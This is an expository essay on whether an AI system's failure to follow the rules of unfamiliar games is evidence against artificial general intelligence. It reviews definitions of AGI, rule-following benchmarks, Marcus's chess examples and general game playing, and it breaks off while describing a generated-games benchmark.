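# Whether Failing to Follow New Rules Is Evidence Against Artificial General Intelligence

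## New rules, general intelligence and evidence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with broad, roughly human-level ability. Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997, and Shane Legg independently coined it in 2001 (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*). Researchers still disagree about what counts as AGI and how to recognize it. One common test is to have a system play an unfamiliar game. People can read the rules of a game they have never seen and immediately play it legally, and some critics argue that an AI system that cannot do this is not generally intelligent, however good it is at other things.

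Suppose a person and a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, each receive the rulebook of a board game that is new to them. The person plays slowly and rather badly but never breaks a rule. The model plays three sensible turns, then moves a piece across a river, which the rules forbid. The model may be unable to learn new rules. It may also have processed the rule correctly but failed to track the river's position, or applied the rules of a better-known game in which pieces cross water freely. Or the software that passed its move to the board may have garbled it. Only some of these explanations would count against general intelligence, and how much they count depends on what one means by the term.

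Something close to the river-crossing case has happened in a real test. Lucca (2026), in *Legal Is Not Good*, tested two small language models on hexfolk, a two-player strategy game that did not exist before November 2026, so no model could have seen its rules beforehand. A referee program logs every move that breaks a rule or that it cannot parse, and then ends the player's turn. Both models were given the rules, and both made such moves on 98% of their decisions. Lucca did not test frontier models, the strongest current systems, so the figure does not show how well they would follow the rules.

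### Model, context and harness

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes what text is likely to follow. Training on a very large amount of text adjusts its parameters, the stored numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The parameters then stay fixed in ordinary use, so a rulebook pasted into the conversation adds to the model's input without changing them. Anything the model learns from the rulebook is through in-context learning, which *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as acquiring new rules, knowledge and procedures from the input without updating the parameters. This makes the comparison with a person a little inexact, because someone who learns a game may still know it days later, whereas the model needs the rules again in its next conversation unless other software has saved them.

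A model also cannot move a piece by itself. Surrounding software, called the harness, has to describe the board, keep any notes, and carry out the move that the model writes down. Liu and colleagues built a harness that presents web applications, a computer desktop and a simulated two-armed robot as the same kind of graphical screen. It gives the model a few tools for looking at the screen, acting on it, viewing a demonstration and declaring the task finished.

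In hexfolk, the two models' invalid moves fell from 98% to none when, instead of writing out their own moves, they picked a number from a list of moves that the game engine had already found to be legal. The models' parameters were the same in both conditions, so the improvement came from the harness, which now checked the moves against the rules for them.

Burnell and colleagues, whose framework comes from Google DeepMind, compare the problem to deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, partly because developers often do not disclose how its components fit together, and they ask that people in the comparison group get the same tools. A claim that a model broke a rule is therefore always about the model in a particular harness.

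### Three kinds of task

Reports that an AI system failed at new rules group together tasks that make different demands. In a rulebook task, such as Hexfolk, the player gets the rules before play begins. Scientific American's *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange* proposes another rulebook task, the "Gardner test", named after Martin Gardner, who wrote about mathematical games. A system would receive the rules of a strategy game, in plain English, only when the game starts. The proposal builds on general game playing, a research competition in which programs receive rules in a formal mathematical language and play immediately.

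In a rule-discovery task, the player is not told the rules and has to work them out by acting or from examples. ARC-AGI-3, a widely cited benchmark, is one such task. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, describe it as a set of unfamiliar interactive games without written instructions, in which a model must discover how each game works, infer its goal and decide how to act. A system can fail there by exploring badly or by settling on a wrong guess. Neither is a failure to obey a stated rule, so a headline saying that a system "could not follow the rules" of such a game would misdescribe the failure.

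Other tests alter the rules of familiar games. Scientific American mentions reverse tic-tac-toe, in which the first player to make three in a row loses, and tic-tac-toe on boards of four or five squares a side. The tester may state the change or leave the player to find it. Either way, the system's training text contained many examples and discussions of the ordinary game, and habits learned from them can help or hurt. On a larger board most of these habits still work, so a legal game is weak evidence that the system learned the new rules. In the reverse game they lead to bad moves, and a loss may reflect those habits more than any general inability to learn a new game. Such variants are quick to invent, which probably explains their popularity in informal tests, but the results are hard to interpret.

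Whether results on one kind of task carry over to another depends on the system. Liu and colleagues presented the same rules both as a written description and as a video of a person applying the rule without stating it. Learning from the video is a mild form of rule discovery. On computer tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 81.8% of the time with either form, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded 75.5% of the time with text and 77.3% with video. The four weaker models all did worse with video, by 6.1 percentage points on average; DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 23.6% to 14.5%. Testing that model only on demonstrations would have underrated its ability to use written rules.

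### Four abilities

"Following the rules" can also mean reciting a rule, applying it to one position, complying with all the rules over a whole game, or playing well. A player who can do one of these may not be able to do the next.

Liu and colleagues measured something close to recitation by asking each system a multiple-choice question about the rule before its first action. With rules taught by video, GPT-6 Astra answered 97.3% of the questions about computer tasks and 98.0% of those about robot tasks correctly. It then completed 57.7% of the matching computer runs and 19.6% of the robot runs. Picking the right answer from a list is easier than stating a rule unprompted, and steering a robot arm using camera views or completing a long computer workflow is hard for reasons unrelated to rules. Still, the gap of about forty points on the computer tasks shows that a correct answer about a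 rule is poor assurance that the system will complete the task under it.

Applying a rule to a single position is a narrower task and easier to score. *LUDOBENCH* (2026) contains isolated positions from the board game Ludo, with the rules supplied. Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-Chat chose illegal moves less than 1% of the time, and a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, did so about 40% of the time. Qwen-Plus had an illegal-move rate of only 4% overall, which obscured its failure on 43% of the positions in which the dice would carry a piece past the exact finishing square. Models playing Hexfolk had a similar weakness. Lucca included in the prompt the rule that a city can train a unit only on an empty tile, but attempts to train in an occupied city still made up 75% of one model's invalid moves and 43% of the other's.

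Small error rates add up over a whole game. If each move independently has a 99% chance of being legal, a player has only about a 60% chance of making fifty moves without a violation. A full game may also require state tracking, which means keeping a correct record of the current situation, such as where the pieces stand. Some harnesses restate the position before every move. When a harness doesn't, the same model may look much worse at following rules even though it hasn't misunderstood any.

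Playing well is different from following the rules. When the hexfolk harness allowed only legal moves, the larger of the two models won 10% of its fifty games against an opponent that picked legal moves at random, and the smaller won 2%. The random opponent followed the rules perfectly without understanding anything, and a beginner at chess can lose every game and still know the rules. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess (2026)* makes the same distinction, arguing that a strong move takes judgement but checking legality is a bounded procedure, so a player who knows the rules should slow down in an unfamiliar position but still follow them. OpenAI's GPT-5, set to a moderate amount of reasoning, proposed illegal moves in more than 10% of unfamiliar chess positions, although it used roughly five times as much reasoning on them as on familiar ones.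 The rules of chess were not new to it, so the result concerns applying known rules in unfamiliar positions.

The critics' argument is about compliance, which means doing only what the stated rules allow. Showing that a system can recite the rules doesn't answer this argument, because it could still break them. Whether the system loses the game is irrelevant, since it can lose while following every rule.

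### What "general" means

Definitions of AGI fall into families according to what they count as the achievement, and the same illegal move weighs differently in each.

One family of definitions is based on breadth of capability. In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) grade systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks. A "Competent AGI", the level they think best matches earlier uses of the term, performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. A system could meet that standard and still fail at some tasks, even embarrassingly. But the definition also treats the ability to learn new tasks as a prerequisite of generality, so a lasting inability to learn to follow new rules would count against a system more than an ordinary gap in its abilities.

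Another family of definitions compares a system with a profile of human mental abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as a system that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from a century of test results, and gives each a tenth of the total score, with 100% meaning AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Tasks with new rules draw on several of these abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 scored seven points out of ten, includes drawing conclusions from stated premises and inferring unstated rules from feedback. Working memory, where it scored four, includes updating a list through a series of operations, which resembles state tracking. Long-term memory storage, where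 it scored zero, includes retaining a procedure. An illegal move might come from a weakness in any of these, and an observer cannot tell which from the move alone.

Economic definitions of AGI are based on performance at work. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's newer principles put less weight on AGI, according to heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), but the charter's wording remains the standard example of an economic definition. Very few jobs involve playing unfamiliar board games, so under this definition an illegal move in one matters only to the extent that it predicts trouble with the new procedures, forms and policies that regularly arise in jobs, and that connection needs separate evidence.

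The last family of definitions equates intelligence with efficiency at acquiring skills, as François Chollet proposed in 2019. Under these definitions, if a system learns an unfamiliar game slowly or not at all, that bears directly on how intelligent it is.

Differences between definitions can reverse a verdict on AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Judged on evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under the performance-based definition. It failed under the psychometric and skill-acquisition definitions, and was undetermined under the economic one without data on whether the systems replace labour. One author did all the scoring, so the exact pattern is open to argument. It is easier to accept the practical lesson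 that someone who claims a failure refutes AGI has to specify which definition of AGI they mean.

### Evidence and proof

A failure is evidence against AGI if an AGI is less likely to fail that way than a system that is not an AGI. The ratio of these two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, determines how strong the evidence is. Suppose the referee rejects moves over a missing bracket, and would reject an AGI's moves as often as a lesser system's. The rejections are then no evidence either way, however many there are. But if the system repeatedly breaks a rule that is short, clear and in view, the failures are evidence against AGI, because an AGI would seldom do that and a narrower system often might.

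Under this definition, a critic who counts an illegal game against a system must also count a legal game in its favour, though not necessarily by the same amount. If an AGI is less likely to break the rules, it is more likely to keep them. The random player in hexfolk never broke a rule, so compliance alone should not be given much weight.

A single illegal move would prove that a system is not an AGI only if no AGI could ever make one. Scientific American comes close to this position, saying that a general intelligence that passes the Gardner test would by definition follow the rules perfectly and that any departure is a fail. That standard can be used to score a test, but as a definition of general intelligence it would exclude anyone who has ever made an illegal move in a board game. Morris and colleagues are more careful about a similar list of challenges, which includes cooking in an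 arbitrary kitchen. They write that failing some of them "may indicate" that a system is not an AGI, and that passing them may not be enough to show that it is. Burnell and colleagues go further and hold that a system that lags behind people in even one of their ten mental faculties clearly cannot match human generality. Their stronger wording is justified because they base their measure of a faculty on many tasks and a large sample of adults, which is far more evidence than a single illegal move provides.

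Evaluators should examine a reported failure in a particular order before they attach probabilities to it. They should first identify the argument and the exact claim about AGI that it is meant to refute. They should then check that the rules were new to the system, because otherwise the failure doesn't show an inability to follow new rules. Next, they should find out which part of the task the system failed, and whether the test conditions, including the harness, could have caused the failure. People should then attempt the same task under the same conditions. If these checks don't explain the failure, evaluators should decide how much slow learning and uneven skill count under the chosen definition of AGI, and only then how far to revise their estimate. A test designed to settle the question has to meet all these requirements in advance.

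## State the argument and the claim it is meant to refute

Written out in full, the critics' argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AGI can comply with clearly stated rules that are new to it.
2. This system received clearly stated new rules and broke them.
3. It broke them because it was unable to comply, and not because of a garbled move, missing information about the position or some other outside cause.
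4. Therefore this system is not an AGI.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject at least one premise. A report of a failure normally shows only that the system broke the rules. Evaluators need the details of the test to tell whether the system was unable to follow them. They can consider whether an AGI would have to be able to follow the rules before they know anything about the test, because that depends on what one means by AGI.

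### The Gardner test

Vinay Chaudhri, who used to lead AI research at SRI International and has taught logic programming at Stanford, makes the strictest version of the argument. In Scientific American, he proposed the Gardner test, in which nobody may help the system once it has the rules and the game begins. He would start with Connect Four, Hex and Pentago, which are common in general game playing competitions, and add games that Martin Gardner wrote about.

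To pass the Gardner test, a system must follow the rules perfectly and also master any strategy game on the spot. A system that never broke a rule but played like a beginner would fail, so anyone who reports that a model failed the test has to explain whether it broke the rules or just played badly.

Chaudhri wants perfection because people might use such systems where one misapplied rule could be disastrous, such as in military systems that apply rules of engagement or digital money that must obey rules of ownership. That risk is a good reason to demand perfection before using a system for such work, but it has little to do with whether the system is generally intelligent. Nobody doubts the general intelligence of a soldier who misapplies the rules of engagement, even though his mistake is dangerous.

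He makes a separate claim about AGI, that any path to it must go through systems that can interpret, adapt to and rigidly follow the rules people set. He supports this mostly with a human example, arguing that if the chess champion Magnus Carlsen gave up chess, Carlsen could still be a decent contender for an all-round games title. The example makes it plausible that general intelligence includes picking up new games, but it doesn't show that general intelligence includes never making a mistake in them.

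### Marcus's argument from chess

In *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, an essay from the end of June 2025, Gary Marcus starts with chess, a game whose rules are not new to any language model. The rules are all over the web, and he assumes that training text also includes millions of games. If a model still breaks the rules, his case is stronger than it would be with an obscure game.

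He asked ChatGPT whether a queen can jump over a knight. ChatGPT correctly said no, explaining that only knights can jump. In a game that a reader sent him, ChatGPT then jumped over a knight with its queen. Mathieu Acher, a computer scientist in France, ran games against o3, then one of OpenAI's newer reasoning models. It made an illegal move after four moves in one game and after six in another. In one position, o3 tried an illegal pawn capture that would have exposed its own king to check.

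Marcus thinks language models make illegal chess moves because they lack world models, which he defines as persistent, stable and updatable internal representations of some set of things. A traditional chess program keeps a record of the board and updates it after every move. A language model, on his account, continues familiar sequences. This works in the opening, because only twenty positions are possible after White's first move and the popular replies are in countless books and websites. By the middle of the game there are billions of possible positions, few of them in any training text, and the model starts to make illegal moves. The Decoder's *Gary Marcus calls the belief in LLM understanding* covers a conversation in which Marcus told the former world champion Garry Kasparov that models "will repeat the rules" without an internal model of what is going on.

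Marcus's argument has an extra step. He infers from the illegal moves that the system has no stable model of the board, and then infers from the missing model that it is far from AGI. This step lets him connect chess to other errors, such as invented book titles in a newspaper's summer reading list and a mistake by the chatbot Grok 3 in tic-tac-toe. He played Grok with the letters y and z in place of X and O. He won in four moves, but Grok did not recognize the win and kept playing.

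But the extra step is also easier to attack. Illegal moves can have other causes, and the argument fails if one of those explains them better. Marcus mentions research from January 2023 that made a solid case that a system that played Othello had an internal model of the board, though he knew of nothing similar for more complicated games. The missing model also may not matter in itself. *Levels of AGI*, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarizes it, judges a system by what it can do, not how it does it. On that view, a system that played legal chess without an internal model of the board would lose no credit.

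Much of the essay's evidence is anecdotal, and all of it concerns systems that are now more than a year old. Marcus added in August 2025 that Acher had found GPT-5 still struggling to follow the rules. Researchers later measured how often GPT-5 makes illegal moves in unfamiliar positions, and that rate supports the claim that such failures are regular better than any single game a reader sends in.

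### How strong a claim each critic needs

Critics can mean three different things when they argue that an AGI would follow new rules:

- **One violation refutes AGI.** An AGI would never break a clearly stated rule, so the probability of a violation, if the system is an AGI, is zero.
- **Systematic violation refutes AGI.** An AGI might slip now and then, but it would not keep breaking clear rules under fair conditions.
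- **Systematic violation makes AGI less likely.** An AGI could fail in this way, but a lesser system is more likely to.

Chaudhri treats any departure from the rules as showing that the system is not a general intelligence, so he needs the claim that one violation is enough. He could drop that claim without losing much, because his view that the path to AGI goes through rule-following depends only on the claim about systematic violation. He could still require a perfect score for safety.

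Marcus writes that inducing the rules of chess "should be table stakes for AGI", meaning a minimum requirement. To refute a claim of AGI on that basis, he must show that a system breaks the rules systematically, because a single illegal queen move would not be enough. His own comment on such a move, that no experienced player would try it, appeals to what people normally do rather than to perfection.

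Marcus's predictions need less support. Graham's *A knockout blow for LLMs?* quotes a passage in which Marcus discusses a puzzle that Herbert Simon solved with AI in 1957 and concludes that the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI "seem truly remote". This is a claim about how likely a kind of system is to become AGI. Someone could accept that o3 was not an AGI and still expect a later language model to be one.

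Julian Togelius and colleagues also draw the more modest kind of conclusion. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* presents their argument that AI still struggles with any game it has never seen, and that this suggests AGI remains far away. DeGeurin's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes them as saying it is "not at all clear" that current methods suit the problem. Video games rarely come with a complete rulebook, so much of this difficulty probably lies in discovering the rules. That difficulty would be evidence against AGI, but it wouldn't show that any system failed to follow a rule it had been given.

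A defender needs a different reply to each claim. If the critic claims that one violation refutes AGI, the defender need only point to a competent adult who has made an illegal move. If the critic relies on systematic violations, the defender has to show that the failures disappear under fair conditions, or that the definition of AGI in question doesn't require following the rules. If the critic claims only that violations make AGI less likely, the critic can concede that an AGI might fail, and the defender has to argue that it would fail about as often as a lesser system.

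### Programs that never break a new rule

If following new rules were enough for general intelligence, AGI would have arrived two decades ago. In 2005 the AAAI, a scientific association for AI research, hosted the first International General Game Playing Competition. *The International General Game Playing Competition* (Genesereth and Björnsson, 2013) reports that the event renewed interest in general approaches to game playing at a time when the best-known programs each played a single game. *Regular Games* (2025) describes general game playing as an attempt to make AGI concrete within games.

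Each program received the rules when the match started, then had a fixed time to analyse them (five or ten minutes, according to IEEE Spectrum) and about a minute for each move. The organizers liked to vary familiar games, such as checkers on a cylindrical board or tic-tac-toe on nine boards at once.

The rules came in Game Description Language (GDL), which expresses a game as statements in logic. A position is a set of facts. In tic-tac-toe, these are the contents of each cell and whose turn it is. Everything else follows from rules about those facts. With the names slightly simplified, the rule for making a mark is:

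`legal(P, mark(R, C)) <= true(cell(R, C, blank)) & true(control(P))`

Player P may mark the cell in row R and column C if that cell is blank and P has the turn. Rules that use the word `next` give the position that results from a move. The chosen cell then contains the player's mark, the other cells stay the same, and the turn passes. The `terminal` rules determine when the game ends, and the `goal` rules assign each player a score from 0 to 100, such as 100 for completing a line and 50 for a draw. Tic-tac-toe fits in fewer than 50 lines, and chess may take several hundred.

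At each turn, a game-playing program can use an automated reasoner to derive every move that the `legal` rules allow in the current position. Because it chooses only from these moves, it never makes an illegal one, even in a game it received a few minutes earlier, though it may choose badly. It uses the `next` rules in the same way to keep an exact record of the position.

This guarantee assumes that the program has no bugs and that the game description is correct. The forum thread *General Game Playing Competition* reports that a program called Maligne refused to play a chess variant in one competition, and that its programmers traced the refusal to an error in the game description. The organizers voided the round and replayed it with corrected rules.

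The better programs also play well. The largest improvement came from Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates how good a move is by playing out many partly random games after that move. A program called CadiaPlayer used it to win the competition three times. In 2012 CadiaPlayer beat a human opponent, Chris Welty.

Nobody calls these programs AGI. They cannot hold a conversation, and the original GDL covers only finite games without chance or hidden information. Genesereth and Björnsson acknowledged that the technology had found little use outside game playing. They reserved the name "really general game playing" for a much harder task, in which a program would have only its sensors, its possible actions and a measure of how well it was doing. So a program can follow new rules, and even play well under them, without being AGI.

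A critic could fairly object that people had done the difficult part by translating the rules into logic, whereas the Gardner test requires the system to cope with English. However, language models can now do some of this translation. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reports that a model asked directly for moves often gives illegal ones. The researchers instead had the model turn the English rules and some sample play into a Python program that lists the legal moves, computes the next position and checks whether the game is over. A search algorithm then used the program to choose moves. If the translation is correct, the system can avoid illegal moves just as a GDL player does.

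Marcus could take this result as support, since the Python program is the sort of explicit model he thinks language models lack. A defender could reply that the language model wrote the program. Both can be right, because Marcus is talking about the language model alone and the defender is talking about the model together with the code it writes. An illegal move by the model alone doesn't refute a claim that the combined system is an AGI.

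### AlphaZero and the limits of examples

Following new rules could still be necessary for AGI without being sufficient. AlphaZero seems to support this. It learned to play chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) at a superhuman level by playing against copies of itself. Self-play needs the rules of each game before training starts, and Scientific American notes that AlphaZero would be completely lost in a different game. Unlike a general game player, it has extraordinary skill but cannot take in the rules of a new game.

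The same contrast helped make the term AGI popular. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls that the term caught on among researchers who thought their field had become too narrow. They were reacting to projects like Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue couldn't play checkers, as IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out.

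AlphaZero and Deep Blue show that great skill under fixed rules is not general intelligence. They cannot show that general intelligence requires the ability to follow new rules, because they lack nearly every other ability too. AlphaZero, for example, cannot read a sentence or plan a holiday. Testing whether the ability to follow new rules is necessary would take a system that lacks it but matches a capable adult in every other way. Language models come closest, but whether they are generally intelligent is the question in dispute. Examples cannot settle whether the ability is necessary, so the answer has to come from the definition of AGI.

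### Which definitions require compliance

Definitions based on breadth give no single answer on whether a system that cannot follow new rules can be general. Morris and colleagues tolerate gaps in ability but expect a general system to learn new skills. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized them for treating systems as either narrow or general, and proposed five levels of generality. *Defining AI Agents* also describes this scheme. An agent at the top level can do the entire range of human cognitive tasks, which includes following unfamiliar rules, so a system that could not follow them would not reach that level. It might still count as general by Morris and colleagues' looser standard.

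Psychometric definitions are stricter. Aguilera Briones explains that they require parity across the full profile of abilities, so strength in one area cannot make up for a lasting deficit in another. A critic who uses such a definition has to trace the rule-breaking to one of the abilities in the profile, because following the rules of a game is not itself one of them. Aguilera Briones also notes that these definitions leave open whether performance in response to prompts is enough. They therefore do not settle how to judge a model that follows the rules only when someone reminds it to check each move.

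Under economic definitions of AGI, the relevant rules are those of jobs. Marcus quotes a job-based test from Peter Voss, whom he credits with helping to coin the term AGI. Voss would train a system to the level of a college graduate, put it into a few randomly chosen remote jobs, and see whether it learns them as well as a person does, without more time or input. Accounting and customer support have many rules that a newcomer doesn't know, so a system that kept breaking them would fail the test.

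Following new rules seems most clearly necessary for intelligence if intelligence means efficiency at acquiring skills. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), François Chollet defines it this way because enough training data can produce skill without any general ability to reason. A rulebook is a very small amount of data, and a learner who can play legally after reading it once is about as efficient as a learner can be. But some would deny that this is learning. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) raises the question of whether in-context prompting counts under definitions based on transfer to new tasks. A critic who treats failure to follow a prompted rulebook as a failure to learn must also treat success as learning.

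A machine might ignore every rulebook but work out the rules of any game within a few minutes of practice, from the moves the referee rejects, and then never break them. It would fail the Gardner test on its first turn, but it would be odd to deny that it was general for that reason alone. The premise is more defensible if it requires an AGI to be able to learn to follow new rules, from instructions or from experience, about as readily as people do. That version allows a few early mistakes but still excludes a system that keeps breaking a short, clear rule after repeated corrections.

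### Refuting a definition that nobody holds

The usual mistake is to refute a definition of AGI that the other side doesn't accept. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AGI is already here by reasonable standards. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they also wrote that general intelligence has no "bright line" test and that any exact threshold is arbitrary. Suppose a critic replies that they are wrong because a chatbot moved its queen through a knight, and an AGI would follow the rules perfectly. This argument works only against a definition of AGI that requires perfect compliance. To refute Chen and his co-authors, the critic would have to show a pattern of failures and argue that reliable rule-following is so central to general intelligence that no reasonable standard could leave it out.

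Defenders of current systems make the same mistake when they answer Marcus by saying that people break the rules of board games too. Marcus has never asked for perfection. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) gives his 2022 definition of AGI as intelligence that is "flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to" that of humans or better. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) lists him as a co-author of the psychometric definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which also takes human ability as the standard. Human mistakes therefore help the defenders only if people make them about as often as the system does under the same conditions.

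A subtler form of the mistake is to change the definition of AGI during the argument. A critic may argue that an AGI must manage every human cognitive task, show that a model failed at one, and conclude that a company was wrong to claim AGI. Each step sounds reasonable, but the company meant a system that does most economically valuable work, so the premise and the conclusion use different definitions.

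Restating the claim in full usually exposes these problems. "ChatGPT can't even follow the rules of chess, so it isn't AGI" might become: "In mid-2025, o3 repeatedly made illegal chess moves when asked for moves directly. A system as reliable as a competent adult would rarely do that. So o3 was probably not an AGI as Marcus defined the term in 2022." The longer version does not cover later models, or a model that writes its own program to check its moves. It also depends on a comparison with people that someone would still have to make.

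## Check that the rules are new to the system

The critics' argument is about rules that are new to the system, so anyone who reports a failure has to show that the rules were new to it. The same rules can be new to one system and familiar to another. Chess960, for example, is ordinary chess with the back-row pieces shuffled. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) used it to test a model trained on chess. The researchers knew what the training data contained, so they could be sure that the shuffled positions were new to the model. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what GPT-4's training text contained, but it very probably included Chess960, which is popular and well studied.

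An outside tester usually has to argue indirectly that the rules are new, based on when they were written, who has seen them and how closely they resemble published games. The Gardner test does poorly on these criteria, because the rules of Connect Four and Chaudhri's other opening games probably appear many times in a language model's training data.

### How familiar rules mislead

A system that has already seen similar rules can succeed without reading the ones it is given, as with tic-tac-toe on a larger board. Researchers speak of contamination when the training text contains the test itself, but a system can benefit without having seen the exact test. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), GPT-4o and GPT-5 correctly answered 90% to 100% of yes-or-no questions about causes when the prompt agreed with what they had already learned. We can't tell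 from such scores whether a model used the prompt or ignored it.

If the tester alters a familiar rule, exposure to the original can instead cause a failure. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and switching to the remaining door wins a car two times in three. In January 2025, Gary Smith gave OpenAI's o1 a version with only two doors. Once the host has shown the goat behind the other door, the car must be behind the contestant's own, so switching always loses. According to Mind Matters' *AGI Is Not Already Here. LLMs Are Still Not Even Intelligent*, o1 answered two in three and explained that the car might be behind door 3. Smith's prompt had no third door, so the error clearly came from the original problem, but one prompt isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

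Falling back on old rules is a different fault from being unable to follow written ones. A system that cannot follow written rules should do about as badly on any rulebook of similar difficulty. If old habits are to blame, the errors should cluster where the old and new rules disagree, most of them should be moves that the old rules allow, and the system should have less trouble with an unrelated game. Testers can check for this pattern if they work out beforehand what a player following the old rules would do.

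Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) score answers this way in *When Context Misleads*, and find models making the opposite mistake. In their test, worked examples follow a pseudoscientific rule, but the wording hints that the rule doesn't really apply, for instance by presenting it as someone's personal theory, so the correct answer is the real-world one. Of the answers that matched either rule, 55% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and only 14% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's were the real-world answer. Models evidently don't always follow habit over the prompt. Someone who alters a game should therefore say plainly that the altered rule applies, and shouldn't assume that every wrong answer came from habit.

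### Altering a known game

The best-known study of altered rules is now dated, because it tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two other models from early 2023. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) created "counterfactual" versions of eleven tasks by changing a condition of each while keeping the general method of solving it. They argued that a model that had learned the general method should do about as well on both versions.

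In the chess task, a model had to judge whether a four-move opening was legal. Half of the 400 openings were legal, so guessing would score 50%. In the altered version, the knights and bishops swapped starting squares, but every piece moved as usual. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4 scored 87.8% on ordinary chess and 53.6% on the altered version, barely better than guessing.

Perhaps GPT-4 had simply failed to take in the change. To find out, Wu and colleagues added an easier question to each task, which they called a comprehension check. In chess, they asked where the knights and bishops started, and GPT-4 was right every time. It could state the new set-up but made little use of it when judging moves. Other tasks gave similar results for GPT-4:

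| Task | Usual version | Altered version | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging chess openings (knights and bishops swapped) | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET (one rule inverted) | 100% | 61% | 96% |
| Adding two-digit numbers (base 9 instead of base 10) | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90% |
| Predicting a program's output (lists counted from 1 instead of 0) | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |

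An altered task can also be harder than the original, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. In the card game SET, for example, each card has a colour, shape, shading and number, and three cards form a set if each attribute is either the same on all three or different on all three. Any two cards therefore determine the third. The altered rule requires two cards to share a number and the other to differ, which always leaves two possible numbers for the missing card. A player has more to check, so some of GPT-4's 39-point drop may be due to the added difficulty rather than habit.

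The addition results suggest that a critic who saw only GPT-4's first score would have badly underrated its ability to add in base 9. With sixteen worked examples in the prompt, its base 9 accuracy rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. That was still about eleven points below its accuracy in base 10, and Wu and colleagues doubted that more examples would close the gap.

Difficulty also complicates the evidence that models make more illegal moves in unfamiliar chess positions. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, the player to move was in check in only 0.4% of the familiar positions. In the unfamiliar set, positions with the player in check accounted for 57% to 97% of illegal moves, depending on the model. GPT-5, with moderate reasoning, moved illegally in 21.9% of the unfamiliar positions where it was in check. A player in check has few legal moves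 and must notice the threat, so much of the increase may come from the checks rather than from unfamiliarity itself.

Nobody seems to have rerun Wu and colleagues' tasks on current models, but results from related work are more mixed. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) asked models to work out how a game's position would change over seven steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65% on checkers, 75% on a version with compulsory jumps, 85% on one with new goals, and only 5% on one with a smaller board. New goals needn't affect where the pieces go, so that version was a poor test of whether the model relies on habit, but the score didn't fall with compulsory jumps either. The drop on the smaller board is hard to interpret without knowing what else made that version difficult.

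*Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir et al., 2026) tried to remove difficulty as an explanation for models' failures. Models read a commentary on a penalty shootout with five shots per side, then name the winner. Under the usual rules, a shot that hits the net scores a point. Other versions still only require counting, but they award the point for a miss, give victory to the lower score, hand out ice cream instead of points, or have the teams shoot a net into a ball.

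Both reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Nemotron Ultra, were right in all 100 matches under every set of rules. The other models' accuracy fell most when misses scored. The five cheaper models averaged 98.8% under the usual rules and 95.6% when misses scored, while the seven more expensive ones fell from 93.7% to 84.6%. Gemma 2 27B fell from 81% to 48%. A model that kept counting hits would have been right only when the sides tied, which should happen in about a quarter of matches. Gemma did better than that, so even it probably applied the new rule some of the time.

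These results are good evidence that a language model can follow an absurd rule, but weaker evidence that habit caused the remaining errors. Albright and colleagues found that the models were less certain when they were wrong, but concede that this doesn't establish a bias towards real-world rules, because the errors could be due to chance. They also report that three worked examples made the models perform worse, even under the usual rules. But they drew the questions for that comparison from the half on which the models had done worst, so the examples may not be the cause. They describe the task as trivial for people but report no human trial.

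Newer models still have trouble with open-ended questions. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asks models to reason through the consequences of an imagined change to the world, and measures "premise drift", their tendency to stray from that change. The rate was 14.5% for GPT-5.5 and 35.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Sticking to a supposition through a long answer is a less strictly defined task than following a rulebook, so these rates don't predict how often either model would make an illegal move.

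### Generating games by machine

A tester can also have a language model invent hundreds of games instead of altering an existing one. Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this to build the benchmark gg-bench, described in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*. They had o1 write 1,000 rulebooks for two-player games, then turn each one into a program that listed the valid moves and applied the chosen move. Generating the games cost $1,162.

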